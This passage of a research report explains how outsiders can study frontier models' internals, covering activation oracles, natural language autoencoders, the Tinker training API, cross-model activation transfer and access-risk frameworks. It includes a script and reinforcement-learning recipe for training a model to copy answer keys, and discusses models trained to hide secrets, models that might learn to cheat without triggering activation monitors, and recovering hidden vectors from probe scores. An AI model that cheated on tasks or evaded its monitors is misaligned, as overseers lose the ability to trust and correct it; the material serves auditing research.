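Some newer tools skip the dictionary and describe an activation in ordinary language. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, fine-tuned language models to answer questions about activations. The researcher runs the target model on a prompt and saves some activation vectors. She then gives the oracle, a fine-tuned copy of the same model, a question with one placeholder token for each vector, such as "Layer 18: ? ? ? Is this a positive sentiment?" After the oracle's second layer, the software adds each saved vector v to the residual stream h at its placeholder:

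h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖

The double bars mean a vector's length, so the added vector always has the same length as h. Training used about a million examples, in which the oracle answered questions about the target's instructions, classified texts, or predicted the words before or after the saved activations. Training took 10 hours of processor time for an 8-billion-parameter model and 90 hours for Llama 3.3 70B, which is little enough for a host to train an oracle for every model it offers.

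Karvonen and colleagues tested the oracles on models that others had trained to keep secrets. Some of these models gave hints about a word but never said it. The oracle named the word 21 per cent of the time, which is low, but well above the 4 per cent for the best earlier method that used internals. On models with hidden instructions, it scored 59 per cent against 52. It matched or beat the best black-box method on two of the three kinds of secret. In AuditBench, a tool of this kind did worse than the best black-box tools.

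An oracle learns from questions whose answers researchers already know. The natural language autoencoders that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues built at Anthropic don't need such answers. They use two copies of the target model. The first receives an activation and writes a description of it. The second sees only the description and tries to rebuild the activation. Training rewards the first copy for descriptions that let the second rebuild the activation accurately:

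error = average of ‖h − rebuilt h‖²

The trained pairs recovered 60 to 80 per cent of the variation in the activations. In one case, early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The descriptions mentioned Russian long before the reply began, as if the model had classified the user as a Russian speaker. This led the team to training data in which someone had translated the prompts into English but not the replies.

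Researchers can also steer the model by editing the descriptions. They change the text, have the second copy rebuild activations from the old and new versions, and steer with the difference between the two results. When the team changed "rabbit" to "mouse" and made matching edits in descriptions of a half-finished rhyme, Claude ended the rhyme differently about half the time.

A simpler tool, the Jacobian lens, gives a list of words instead of sentences. It multiplies an activation by a fixed matrix for its layer to show which concepts the model is representing. The October edition of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes an improved version, with a public demonstration on Neuronpedia. Neuronpedia also hosts a demonstration of natural language autoencoders for open models.

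Anthropic now partly depends on such tools. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that the company's interpretability team has moved from trying to understand neural networks completely to safety work that can help within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down, and Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way. Anthropic now runs production monitors based on tools that translate activations into text, but Lindsey says the tools aren't yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

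### What a text-only interface would leave out

The developer of a closed model might find text easier to share than vectors, because a paragraph reveals less about the model's design and contains far less data.

But a text-only interface would also hide things that researchers need. Activation oracles and natural language autoencoders both rescale every activation to a standard length, so v and 2v produce the same input. A researcher couldn't use them to measure how strongly three models represented cheating, whereas a probe would give her a number. The descriptions also miss the 20 to 40 per cent of the variation that the second copy fails to rebuild, and she wouldn't know whether that included the part she cared about.

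The descriptions also contain false statements. For a text about Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle that the text never mentioned. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that broad themes were more reliable than details, and that claims repeated at several neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. They could establish this only for claims about the input, which can be checked against the text, and not for claims about the model's internal state, such as that it suspects a test.

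The team had to check such claims indirectly. They found that signs of suspicion were more common when the model was more likely to suspect a test. The signs appeared in only 2 of 50 transcripts of ordinary coding work, and both were conversations about designing evaluations. Outsiders could repeat this kind of check on a closed model if the host let them choose the inputs.

If no description mentioned cheating, researchers would have more trouble interpreting the result, because the model might not be representing cheating or the translator might be omitting it. The host trains the translator and could, by accident or on purpose, produce one that rarely mentions certain subjects. A researcher with access to the vectors could check for this by training her own translator or running a probe, but if she had only the text, she would have to trust the host's translator.

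The host could reduce this problem without releasing the vectors if it returned a reconstruction score with each description, kept old versions of the translator available, and let researchers run their own probes and interventions on the same activations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues similarly recommend using their own tool's descriptions to form a hypothesis, then testing it with another method.

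## How can outsiders train a model without holding its weights?

Probes, steering and written descriptions all examine a model as its developer left it. Some safety research has to change the model first.

To test whether an auditing tool works, a researcher needs a model with a flaw she already knows about, and usually she has to plant the flaw herself. Sheshadri and colleagues planted flaws in open models for AuditBench, and Zhong and colleagues did the same for Pando. Outsiders can't do this with today's frontier models, so most public evidence about auditing tools comes from weaker models.

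She may also want to know whether training removes a behaviour or only hides it. She could train a cheating model on honest solutions, then test it on kinds of task those solutions didn't cover. If it still cheats on those, it has only learned not to cheat on the kinds of task it was trained on.

Training can also show what a model can do when someone deliberately draws out its capabilities. Before releasing the weights of its Inkling models, the American AI company Thinking Machines Lab fine-tuned versions to comply with harmful requests and tested them on hacking and on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear tasks. The company's post *A Safe Path to Open Weights* reports that these versions were comparable to open models already available, but it gives no scores.

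### Tinker's basic calls

Thinking Machines also runs Tinker, a paid service that lets outsiders do this kind of training on models it hosts. The user writes a short Python script that runs on an ordinary computer, and the company's processors do the heavy computation. Thinking Machines' *Tinker* lists a few main functions:

- `forward_backward` runs the model on a batch of examples, measures its error and computes the gradient.
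- `optim_step` uses the gradient to update the trainable parameters.
- `sample` generates text from the trained model.
- `save_state` stores a checkpoint.

Suppose a researcher has collected transcripts in which a programmer copies the answer key, and wants a model that does the same. Her whole training loop could look like this:

```python
import tinker
from tinker import types

service = tinker.ServiceClient()
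trainer = service.create_lora_training_client(
    base_model="Qwen/Qwen3-8B", rank=16).result()

for epoch in range(3):
    for batch in cheating_transcripts:
        grads = trainer.forward_backward(batch, "cross_entropy")
        update = trainer.optim_step(types.AdamParams(learning_rate=1e-4))
        print(grads.result().loss)
        update.result()

trainer.save_state("cheater").result()
sampler = trainer.save_weights_and_get_sampling_client().result()
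reply = sampler.sample(prompt, 1, types.SamplingParams(max_tokens=200)).result()
```

The loss function, `cross_entropy`, is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the correct next token. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69, and 0.9 gives 0.11, so reducing the loss makes the model more likely to write what the transcripts contain. `AdamParams` holds the settings for Adam, a common rule for turning gradients into parameter changes. Each `.result()` waits for the server to finish. The script sends the update request before the gradient is ready. This is safe because the server carries out requests in the order the user submits them, according to Thinking Machines' *TrainingClient*.

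The script contains no layer numbers or module names. To train another model, the researcher changes the string `"Qwen/Qwen3-8B"` and prepares her examples with the new model's tokeniser. Training calls therefore avoid nearly all the naming problems that arise with activations.

### Custom losses and reinforcement learning

The researcher can also write her own loss function. It receives the log-probability of each target token and returns a single number, L. Training needs the gradient of L with respect to the trainable parameters θ, which the chain rule splits into two factors:

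∂L/∂θ = Σₜ (∂L/∂ℓₜ) · (∂ℓₜ/∂θ)

Here ℓₜ is the log-probability of token t. Her laptop can compute the first factor, which depends only on her function, while the server computes the second, which depends on the model. She sends only the tokens and one number for each, and her code never runs on the machine that holds the weights. But this method needs an extra pass through the model, because the server has to produce the log-probabilities before her laptop can use them. Thinking Machines now also has custom losses that the server runs in a single pass.

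The same calls are enough for reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from scores instead of examples. To produce a cheating model this way, the researcher samples eight replies to a coding task and scores them on her own computer, with 1 for copying the answer key and 0 for anything else. If two replies cheat, the average score is 0.25. Each cheating reply then gets a weight of 1 − 0.25 = 0.75, and each honest one gets −0.25. Her loss is:

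L = −Σ (weight of the reply) × (log-probability of the reply)

A researcher scores a model's cheating replies higher than its honest ones. One update based on these scores makes the cheating replies slightly more likely and the honest ones slightly less likely. She repeats this with new tasks until the model cheats regularly. She then saves a checkpoint, reverses the scores and continues training to test whether this can remove the habit.

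### How LoRA lets many users share a model

Tinker doesn't change the model's original weights. It uses low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes them and trains a small add-on, the adapter. For a weight matrix W, the adapter consists of two thin matrices, A and B, and the model computes:

y = Wx + B(Ax)

If W is 4,096 × 4,096, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. With a rank of 16, A is 16 × 4,096 and B is 4,096 × 16, so together they contain 131,072 numbers, less than 1 per cent as many as W. The rank limits how complicated the change to W can be.

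A rank-16 LoRA adapter for all the attention and MLP matrices in Llama 3.1 8B has about 42 million parameters and takes up 84 MB at two bytes each. The model itself takes up 16 GB. If 100 researchers each trained a full copy, the copies alone would need 1,600 GB, whereas one shared model with 100 adapters would need about 24 GB. Training also needs memory for gradients and the Adam optimizer's state, but with LoRA the server stores these only for the adapters.

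Sharing also saves computation. The server can put tokens from many users into one batch, multiply them all by W at once, and then add each user's B(Ax) to the results for that user's tokens. Moritz and Griggs, who built an open version of Tinker's server, write that one base model can serve thousands of users this way.

Tinker does not offer full fine-tuning, which changes every weight. Thinking Machines believes that LoRA performs as well for many important uses, especially reinforcement learning. The company has a commercial interest in this claim, but an adapter is probably enough to plant a flaw. If an adapter fails to remove a behaviour, the result is harder to interpret, because a larger change to the weights might have succeeded. The researcher could try again with a higher rank, which would help but wouldn't rule out that possibility.

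### Services that fix the training method

An ordinary fine-tuning service gives users much less control. They upload examples, or a way of grading replies, and the provider trains the model with its own algorithm. Redwood Research's *The Thinking Machines Tinker API is good news for AI control* points out that this works well for people who want exactly that algorithm.

| Experiment | OpenAI's fine-tuning service | Tinker |
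|---|---|---|
| Plant a flaw with written examples | Yes | Yes |
| Reward a behaviour with reinforcement learning | Only with OpenAI's method | Yes, with the researcher's own method |
| Try a new loss function | No | Yes, if it uses only token log-probabilities |
| Penalise an internal pattern during training | No | No |
| Download the result and study its internals elsewhere | No | Yes, for models with open weights |

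The fourth experiment is important for safety because a model trained against a detector that reads its activations might stop cheating, or it might learn to cheat without setting off the detector. A researcher needs a loss that includes activations to find out which happens, but Tinker doesn't pass activations to custom losses. She could run the experiment on her own hardware with an open model.

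OpenAI is closing its self-serve fine-tuning on a timetable given in its *Deprecations*. On 7 May 2026, it stopped accepting organisations that had never fine-tuned a model. On 2 July, it also shut out those that hadn't used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers can start new training jobs until 6 January 2027, and can use their existing fine-tuned models until OpenAI retires the base models they were built on.

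OpenAI's fine-tuning service already offered few models. A user in the OpenAI forum thread *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform* complained that it offered only versions of GPT-4.1 for training on examples and only o4-mini for reinforcement learning. OpenAI scheduled o4-mini and its fine-tuned versions for shutdown on 23 October 2026. Outsiders will therefore soon lose their main way to train a closed OpenAI model, though it never covered the company's current best models.

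### Training a closed model through Tinker

In November 2026, Tinker briefly let users fine-tune and sample from a model without access to its weights, as a shared interface for closed models would have to do. Thinking Machines' *Introducing Inkling 2 Small* (2026) announced the mixture-of-experts model, which has 594 billion parameters and was available to anyone with a Tinker account. The weights were closed while outside testers finished their safety checks, and users couldn't download their own trained checkpoints either. Thinking Machines planned to publish the weights and allow checkpoint downloads the following week.

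Inkling 2 Small is a large model but not a frontier one. In the company's own test of 69 programming tasks for graphics processors, it solved an average of 54, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 63. The arrangement still shows that a company can sell training on a closed model of this size without handing over the weights. Training was also cheap for users. TrustList's *Inkling 2 Small* (2026), an entry in a software directory, lists a price of $1.50 per million training tokens at the shorter of two context lengths, so three passes over 2,000 transcripts of 1,000 tokens each would cost $9.

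The contract is less suited to research than the calls are. Under Thinking Machines' *Service Terms of Use*, last revised in January 2026, the company can monitor what customers do and remove a model at any time. Removing a closed model would prevent others from repeating experiments on it. Customers may not reverse engineer any part of the service or use it for "benchmarking or competitive analysis of the Service". Under the terms, the services include the company's own models, so a literal reading could forbid a study that compares Inkling's safety with that of a rival model.

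Thinking Machines probably doesn't intend this. It has invited researchers to scrutinise its models, and its *Announcing Safety Research Grants* offers up to $50,000 in Tinker credits for safety work on open-weight models. But someone planning a critical study would want written permission.

### Other providers with the same calls

Other groups copied Tinker's interface almost immediately. The project page for NovaSky's *SkyRL*, an open-source training library, dates the first release of Moritz and Griggs's server to 6 October 2025, less than a week after Tinker's launch. The following February, Griggs, Moritz and Tang (2026) announced that any script written for Tinker could run unchanged on a user's own processors through SkyRL. They complained that new training methods usually ran only in the software their creators had chosen, and that moving one elsewhere took days or weeks, if anyone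 did it at all.

GKE Labs' *OpenRL* is another version that users can run themselves. Twinkle's *Tinker Client* shows how little a researcher has to change to switch hosts. Her script connects to a different server when she supplies its address and a key:

```python
service = ServiceClient(base_url=other_host, api_key=other_key)
```

The rest of the loop uses the same `forward_backward` and `optim_step` calls. Two commercial providers, Baseten and Together AI, also use these names. The methods in Baseten's hosted service, Loops, match Tinker's, including `save_weights_and_get_sampling_client`. The server described in Together AI's *API Reference* can train either an adapter or all the weights, so the same style of call can also support full fine-tuning.

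These copies widen the choice of hardware more than the choice of models. Moritz and Griggs give instructions for training Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B on eight processors, and NovaSky's *Releases* lists support for Nemotron 3 and Qwen 3.5, all of which are open-weight models. A host can train only the models it holds, so no copy of Tinker's software can train Claude or GPT unless Anthropic or OpenAI runs it.

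### Adding activations to a training interface

Redwood Research, an AI safety group, thinks AI companies could plausibly do most of their research without giving researchers direct access to dangerous weights. Some of it, such as most work on reinforcement learning algorithms, could go through an interface like Tinker, which can also hide the model's architecture. Other work, such as making models run faster, needs deeper access but can usually use small models or early checkpoints. This is Redwood's judgement rather than a measurement, and Redwood had early access to Tinker in exchange for bug reports. The argument extends to outsiders, since a company that already runs such an interface for its staff would have less to build for them.

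Redwood names research on internals as the main exception. In the discussion of its post, one participant suggested adding a few calls for activations, for example to train probes. Another replied that each new call complicates the system, and that users might be able to combine several calls to get around its security. The same person worried that if a user's own computer works out each change to the activations, the delay would hold up everyone else in the batch on a shared server.

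A third participant pointed to NNsight, which avoids the delay by running the user's operations on the server. The objection was that Tinker is easier to secure because users can't run arbitrary code alongside the weights. Defenders of NNsight answered that its graphs allowed only simple operations, but NNsight has since switched to sending source code, which strengthens the objection.

A closed host could avoid both problems by accepting activation requests only as data. To steer the model, a researcher would upload a vector, a layer number and a strength. The server would add the vector only to her tokens, much as it already does with adapters. This would allow probing and steering at a chosen layer, but not experiments that need new code.

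Calls that are harmless individually could still reveal protected information when combined. Suppose the host keeps each activation vector h secret and returns only probe scores, s = w · h + b, for probes that the user supplies. One score reveals very little about h. But if h has 4,096 entries, a user who submits 4,096 linearly independent probes can solve for the whole vector. Besides checking that each request is harmless by itself, the host would have to limit how many probes a user can run on the same activation, or round the scores.

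## Would findings be comparable across models?

A shared interface would standardise how researchers get a result, but not what the result means. If three developers ran the cheating experiment on their models, the vectors would differ in width, typical size and basis, so entry 500 in one model would have no connection to entry 500 in another. The same layer may also do different jobs in different models.

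For instance, an average probe score of 12 in one model and 3 in another wouldn't show that the first represents cheating more strongly, because the first model's internal values may be larger in general. The researcher could still compare how often each model's probe scores a cheating transcript above an honest one, which doesn't depend on the model's units.

### Putting steering strength on a common scale

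Steering results can also be hard to compare because models differ in the scale of their activations. Suppose a steering vector has length 8 in two models. If the residual vectors at the chosen layer have a typical length of 16 in the first model and 400 in the second, the steering vector is half their length in the first and 2 per cent of it in the second. If only the first model changed its behaviour, the difference in scale could be the whole explanation.

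A fairer method sets the push as a share α of the typical length m at that layer:

h′ = h + α · m · v / ‖v‖

With α = 0.1, the host would add a vector of length 1.6 to the first model and one of length 40 to the second, which is 10 per cent in both cases.

In *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) steered open models towards refusal this way, using the median length on ordinary text as m. They tested five strengths and recorded the smallest at which a model refused at least half of a set of harmless prompts. Among the ten models where steering worked, Gemma 2 27B needed an α of 0.1 and Llama 3.1 70B needed 0.8, an eightfold difference even after normalising. Nine of the ten responded to steering at half depth, but Qwen2.5 72B responded only at three-quarters depth.

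One likely reason is that a vector's length is a poor guide to how sensitive the later layers are to a change in one direction. *Five Architectures, One Shared Space* (Gabriel, Olawuyi and colleagues, 2026) found that two directions accounted for 98 to 99.8 per cent of the variation in activations in the middle layers of four small transformers. A change that is small compared with the whole vector could be very large compared with the normal variation along v. A host could therefore report that variation as well as m, and researchers could publish results at several strengths instead of one.

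### Whether separately trained models represent things alike

Findings would be easier to compare across models if different models organised information in similar ways. In 2024, Minyoung Huh and three co-authors proposed that models' representations converge as the models become more capable, an idea they called the Platonic Representation Hypothesis.

Wolfram and Schein (2025), in *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures*, found some evidence of comparability across 24 open models. They ran 2,048 web texts through each model and, at every layer, found the ten texts whose activations were closest to those of a given text. For one text about ice climbing, layer 10 of Llama 3.1 8B and layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B had seven of the ten in common. Two unrelated sets of activations would have about 0.05 texts in common on average. At layer 30 of Llama, the ten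 closest texts were all different from those at layer 10, and six of them were also among the ten closest at layer 40 of Gemma. The models seem to go through a similar sequence of stages, with layers at similar relative depths matching best.

The match in depth is only approximate, however. Layer 10 is 31 per cent of the way through Llama's 32 layers, while layer 20 is 48 per cent of the way through Gemma's 42. A researcher who asked both hosts for the layer at 31 per cent would have got Gemma's layer 13. She could instead search for the best layer in each model, but *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that deeper models can look more alike simply because there are more pairs of layers to try. Wider vectors also inflate several popular similarity scores, even when the representations are unrelated.

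Gröger and colleagues corrected for both effects by shuffling which items were paired and measuring how high the scores went by chance. The trend towards convergence then largely disappeared from measures of overall similarity, but models still agreed about which items were close neighbours. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) replied that the agreement extends beyond close neighbours to the links that connect a whole collection of items, but accepted that exact distances match much less well. Both teams mainly compared vision models with language models, so their results are only indirect evidence about the similarity between two language models.

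For steering vectors, the direction from one concept to another, such as from "cat" to "dog", matters more than either concept's exact position. *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities* (2026) reports that a single rotation aligns these directions well between language models. After the rotation, the average cosine was 0.91 for directions between concepts but only 0.36 for the positions of individual concepts, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated.

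Other results are less encouraging. Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Ventriloquist LLMs*, fitted linear maps between Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3 8B and used one model's output step to read the other's activations. On multiple-choice questions, final-layer activations gave 70 per cent accuracy from Qwen to Llama and 58 per cent in the other direction. Accuracy was zero for activations taken a quarter, half and three-quarters of the way through the layers. They concluded that the models share a way of preparing outputs but not a way of reasoning.

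That conclusion may be too strong. They appear to have sent the mapped mid-layer vectors straight to the output step, skipping the receiving model's remaining layers. A mid-layer vector often isn't in a form that step can use, even in its own model. Gabriel and colleagues also found the closest agreement at the final layer, but they still found a weaker correspondence in the middle layers.

Armstrong and colleagues tested the middle layers more directly. They fitted a linear map from one model's activations to another's, used it to carry over a refusal vector, and measured how much of the effect of the target's own vector it reproduced:

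recovery = (effect of carried vector − effect with no vector) / (effect of target's own vector − effect with no vector)

Across 100 pairs of models, maps fitted on ordinary questions recovered 54 per cent on average. Adding 16 harmful and 16 harmless prompts to the fitting data raised this to 102 per cent. Maps fitted only on school maths problems recovered 2 per cent, and random vectors recovered at most 1 per cent.

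The 54 per cent is the more informative result. A refusal vector is the difference between average activations on harmful and harmless prompts, so a map fitted on both kinds of prompt in both models already contains nearly all the information needed to reconstruct the target's vector. A researcher with labelled prompts could skip the map and have each host compute the vector directly. Maps are more useful when she has labels for only one model's data, or a tool that is hard to rebuild.

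Two further results show why a researcher should test how a vector carried from one model to another affects behaviour. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) reports that even a random vector, once mapped, could have a cosine of up to 0.515 with the target model's refusal vector, because the map was biased towards that direction. In *A Negative Result on Cross-Model Activation Transfer in a Pythia Multi-Hop Setting*, Zhang and Xin (2026) inserted one model's activations into another that was answering questions. Replacing the receiving model's activations cut its accuracy from 8.8 per cent to almost nothing, and correcting the scale of the inserted activations didn't restore it.

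### One adapter pair per model

A common space would let researchers build a tool once and use it on every connected model. Kim, Mun and Han (2026), in *One Adapter Pair per Model*, built such a space for small open models. They ran the models on the same stretches of text and took the residual stream at the last token, halfway through each model's layers. Each stretch ended at a token boundary in every source model, so the models' vectors for that stretch came from exactly the same text. They rescaled each model's vectors to even out differences in size and reduce correlations between entries.

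Each model has its own adapter pair. The encoder E turns an activation into a vector of 3,072 numbers in the common space, and the decoder D turns it back. The pairs are linear, apart from two small networks that all the models share. To translate an activation from model A to model B, the software computes:

h_B ≈ D_B(E_A(h_A))

During training, the decoders learned to rebuild both their own model's activations and the other models' activations for the same text. The encoders also learned to place matching texts close together and different texts apart. Ten models need ten adapter pairs, whereas mapping each model directly to every other would take 90 separate maps.

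Kim and colleagues trained the space on Llama 3.2 3B, Qwen3 4B, SmolLM2 1.7B and Falcon3 3B, then froze it. To connect another model, they trained only that model's adapter pair, on unlabelled text. The new encoder learned to match the average position that the four source models gave each text, and the new decoder learned to rebuild the model's own activations. The main test used OLMo 2 7B. They also connected ten models with 1.2 to 14.8 billion parameters, but all ten came from the same families as the source models.

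The encoders located matching texts very accurately. Given an activation from one model, a search among 3,600 from another found the right text at least 99.6 per cent of the time. On new kinds of text, the right one came first in 61 to 79 per cent of searches. They then tried three tools:

| Tool and measure | Source models | OLMo | For comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared probes, average ranking score | 0.966 | 0.959 | 0.963 for separate probes on the source models |
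| One sparse autoencoder, overlap of active features between two models | 0.59 to 0.61 | 0.60 to 0.61 | About 0.001 by chance |
| Text explainer, kinds of text identified | 88 to 94 per cent | 85 per cent | 95 per cent on its own model |

The probes distinguished nine pairs of text types, such as positive and negative reviews. A ranking score of 1 means a probe always scored the positive example higher, and 0.5 is chance. Some tests were easy. In one, the toxic examples were web comments and the non-toxic ones were news articles, so a probe could succeed by recognising news. But separate probes had the same advantage, so the comparison still shows that shared probes scored almost as well on average. The probe for biased questions transferred worst, scoring 0.853 on OLMo and at least 0.956 on the source models.

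The sparse autoencoder had 32,768 features, with 32 active at a time. An overlap of 0.6 means that two models activated about 24 of the same 32 features on the same text. One feature responded to number words in every model shown and another to nationalities, but Kim and colleagues chose both examples from features with high overlap.

They also report that the shared autoencoder kept 93.8 to 98.8 per cent of the usefulness of one trained separately for each model. These percentages make the shared autoencoder look better than it is, because zero on the scale means deleting the activation altogether. When they replaced activations with the autoencoders' reconstructions, the shared version increased the model's prediction error 2.3 to 5.7 times as much as the separate ones did.

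The text explainer was a natural language autoencoder that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had released for Qwen2.5 7B. Kim and colleagues translated other models' activations into Qwen's form and left the explainer unchanged. A classifier then used each description to predict which of nine kinds of text the model had read. It did well overall but recognised only 6 per cent of OLMo's sentiment examples. The shared sentiment probe worked on OLMo, so the information probably reached the common space and was lost during translation or description.

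In another test, they replaced a model's mid-layer activation at the last token with one translated from another model, then let the remaining layers predict the next token. The prediction matched the receiving model's usual one 72 to 88 per cent of the time, while the two original models agreed with each other 59 to 67 per cent of the time. This suggests that translated mid-layer activations are usable, although the receiving model still had its own activations for all the earlier tokens.

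The main failure came before any of these tests, when Kim and colleagues screened candidate models by checking whether a linear map could match their activations to Llama's. Phi 3.5 mini, Gemma 3 4B, Mistral 7B, Yi 1.5 6B and Apertus 8B all failed, with the right text found less than 5 per cent of the time, compared with more than 98 per cent for the models that passed. So the published results cover only models already shown to be compatible. The screen may have been too strict, since Armstrong and colleagues transferred some tools to and from a Mistral 7B model after scaling every activation to length one.

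Encoding and decoding also lost more information from wider models. The source models kept about 98 per cent of the variation in their activations, but OLMo kept 73 per cent and Qwen3 14B only 59. Both models' activation vectors are longer than the 3,072 numbers in the space, which probably explains much of the loss. Someone would have to build a wider space for frontier models and test it on them.

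A closed developer could fit its own adapter pair privately, since this takes only text and the four open source models. It could then run shared probes without publishing its native vectors. But each new encoder is trained to match the source models, so a common space could omit something that only the new model represents. Such an omission would matter to an auditor looking for a hidden flaw, and Kim and colleagues didn't test for it.

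### What each kind of access can support

Even when two hosts return comparable numbers, researchers can draw different conclusions if the hosts allow different calls. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, sort claims using the computer scientist Judea Pearl's three levels of causal question. These are whether two things occur together, whether changing one changes the other, and what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different. Applied to the cheating study, the levels look like this:

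| What the researcher can do | What she can conclude | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Read activations | The pattern predicts cheating in these transcripts | Whether it affects cheating |
| Read and change activations | Removing the pattern reduces cheating on these tasks | Whether other mechanisms also cause it, and whether the result holds on new tasks |
| Replay one run with a single change, and say what else stays fixed | The model wouldn't have cheated on this task without the pattern | Whether the same is true of other tasks |

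If one developer allows only reading and two allow interventions, a researcher can compare all three models only at the level of prediction. Joshi and colleagues compare this to two iron filings, one magnetised, that look and weigh the same but behave differently when someone brings a magnet near.

Papers don't always distinguish between these levels. In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers, Joshi and colleagues found that roughly half could be read as going beyond the evidence. That figure depends on how they interpreted words such as "encodes", which some authors use loosely.

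### Benchmarks for interpretability methods

Findings can also differ between models because a method works well on one and badly on another. Shared benchmarks can reveal this. *MIB* (Mueller et al., 2025) introduced one with two tracks. The first tests methods for finding a circuit, the small set of components and connections that carries out a task. The second tests methods for finding where a model stores a particular concept.

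To test a circuit, the benchmark replaces everything outside it with activations from a different prompt, then measures how much of the model's original preference for the right answer remains. It repeats this for nine circuit sizes, from 0.1 to 50 per cent of the model. One score is the average gap between the circuit's behaviour and the full model's, so zero is best. Researchers submit their circuits for scoring on private test examples, which makes it harder to tune a method to the test.

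Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, report the results of a competition on this benchmark. Only four teams entered. Some of their scores on two tasks, choosing the right person's name and answering multiple-choice questions about colours, were:

| Method | Names, GPT-2 | Names, Qwen2.5 0.5B | Colours, Gemma 2 2B | Colours, Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
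| Random circuit | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.74 |
| Existing gradient method | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.14 |
| Gradient method that drops unstable connections | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.07 | 0.45 |
| Scoring whole paths | 0.02 | 0.57 | Not entered | Not entered |

Combining several methods and dropping unstable connections produced the best new results overall. But on the same task, scoring whole paths worked almost perfectly on GPT-2 and barely beat chance on Qwen. A researcher comparing the two models with this method could easily mistake its failure on Qwen for a difference between the models. On the concept track, Mueller and colleagues found that sparse-autoencoder features did no better than the raw entries of the activation vector.

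Benchmarks can themselves be unreliable. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) checked SAEBench, the most widely used test suite for sparse autoencoders. He scored the same autoencoder five times with different random seeds. On one measure, its average score was 0.094, but two autoencoders would have to differ by 0.083 for a single run of each to reliably tell them apart. That measure and another sometimes gave lower scores the longer an autoencoder trained, and Chanin recommends dropping both. Only seven of 34 measures told very similar autoencoders apart better than chance.

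The published explanations that some benchmarks rely on may also be wrong. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) had an AI agent repeat six published circuit studies. One study described an attention head as attending to the previous token, but in a wider test the head attended most to that token in only 42 per cent of cases. The agent's underlying model also seemed to have memorized at least one of the studies. Haklay and colleagues propose testing instead whether components with the same description can replace one another.

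Planted flaws give a benchmark known answers, but the way researchers plant them affects how easy they are to find. In AuditBench, Sheshadri and colleagues found that hidden behaviours were easier to uncover when models had learned them from synthetic documents rather than from example conversations. To compare audits, developers would therefore need to plant the same flaw with the same training recipe.

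### What a reporting standard would add

A standard record attached to each result would help researchers tell a difference between models from a difference in procedure. For the cheating study, it might look like this, with invented values:

| Item | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Model version | Exact checkpoint and number format |
| Layer and component | Read from the residual stream after layer 30 of 60; steered after layer 24 |
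| Position | Average over the tokens of each snippet, without the first token |
| Scale | Median length 400 on a named set of web texts; α of 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8 |
| Controls | Twenty random vectors of the same length; cheating and honest snippets matched by task |
| Variation | Five random samples of snippets, with the range of results |

The record needs separate entries for reading and steering because the best place in a model for one may be a poor choice for the other. Pettyjohn, Sakarvadia and colleagues found this in *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale* (2026), when they compared the residual stream, attention and MLPs throughout several models. Token position also affects vector length. In three of the small transformers that Gabriel and colleagues studied, the first token always had the longest vector at the middle layer, so including it could distort the typical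 length.

Controls matter most when the result looks good. Gabriel and colleagues at first seemed able to predict from activations whether the small model Pythia 1.4B would answer a question correctly. But the model had answered 21 of 24 factual questions correctly and none of the 24 arithmetic ones, so they were mostly detecting the type of question. They found no reliable signal among the factual questions alone. A probe for cheating could fail in the same way if the cheating snippets came from harder tasks than the honest ones, and this could happen in all three developers' models at once.

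## What are the risks of opening internals to outsiders?

A standard record makes results easier to compare, but it also reveals more about each model, such as how many layers it has. The calls that produce the results can reveal much more. This creates three risks for developers. A user might bypass the model's safeguards and get harmful help from it. Someone might copy the model, or learn enough about how the company built it to make a similar one. An honest researcher might expose something sensitive by mistake. Protecting against one of these risks may not protect against the others. For example, a filter that blocks dangerous text won't stop anyone from copying the weights.

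### The RUSI taskforce and its matrix

RUSI, a British defence and security think tank, set up a taskforce to map these risks. The taskforce's report, *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), draws on interviews and on three online workshops held between October and December 2025. Thirty-nine experts took part, including evaluators, cybersecurity specialists and people from frontier developers. Participants and other specialists reviewed drafts in early 2026, and RUSI published the report in May. Google supported the project, but the report carries a disclaimer that its views aren't necessarily Google's. The report covers access to closed models only, for evaluation companies and independent researchers but not for regulators.

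The report's main product is an Access–Risk Matrix, which sets types of access against types of risk. An American think tank, the Institute for Security and Technology, had already built a matrix of this general kind in IST's *How Does Access Impact Risk?*, using working groups, interviews and a survey. The RUSI report isn't consistent about how many types of access there are. Its summary counts six and a later table lists seven, while the matrix has eight rows:

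- querying the model
- reading its internals
- changing its internals
- its configuration, such as system prompts
- training data
- evaluation data and results
- connected tools and networks
- the computers that run it

These are the ratings for the three rows that matter most to a research interface:

| Risk | Querying | Reading internals | Changing internals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model theft | Medium | High | Medium |
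| Capability reconstruction (learning enough to build a similar model) | Low | Medium | Not rated |
| Model manipulation (lasting changes, such as backdoors) | Not rated | Not rated | High |
| Safety bypass | High | Medium | High |
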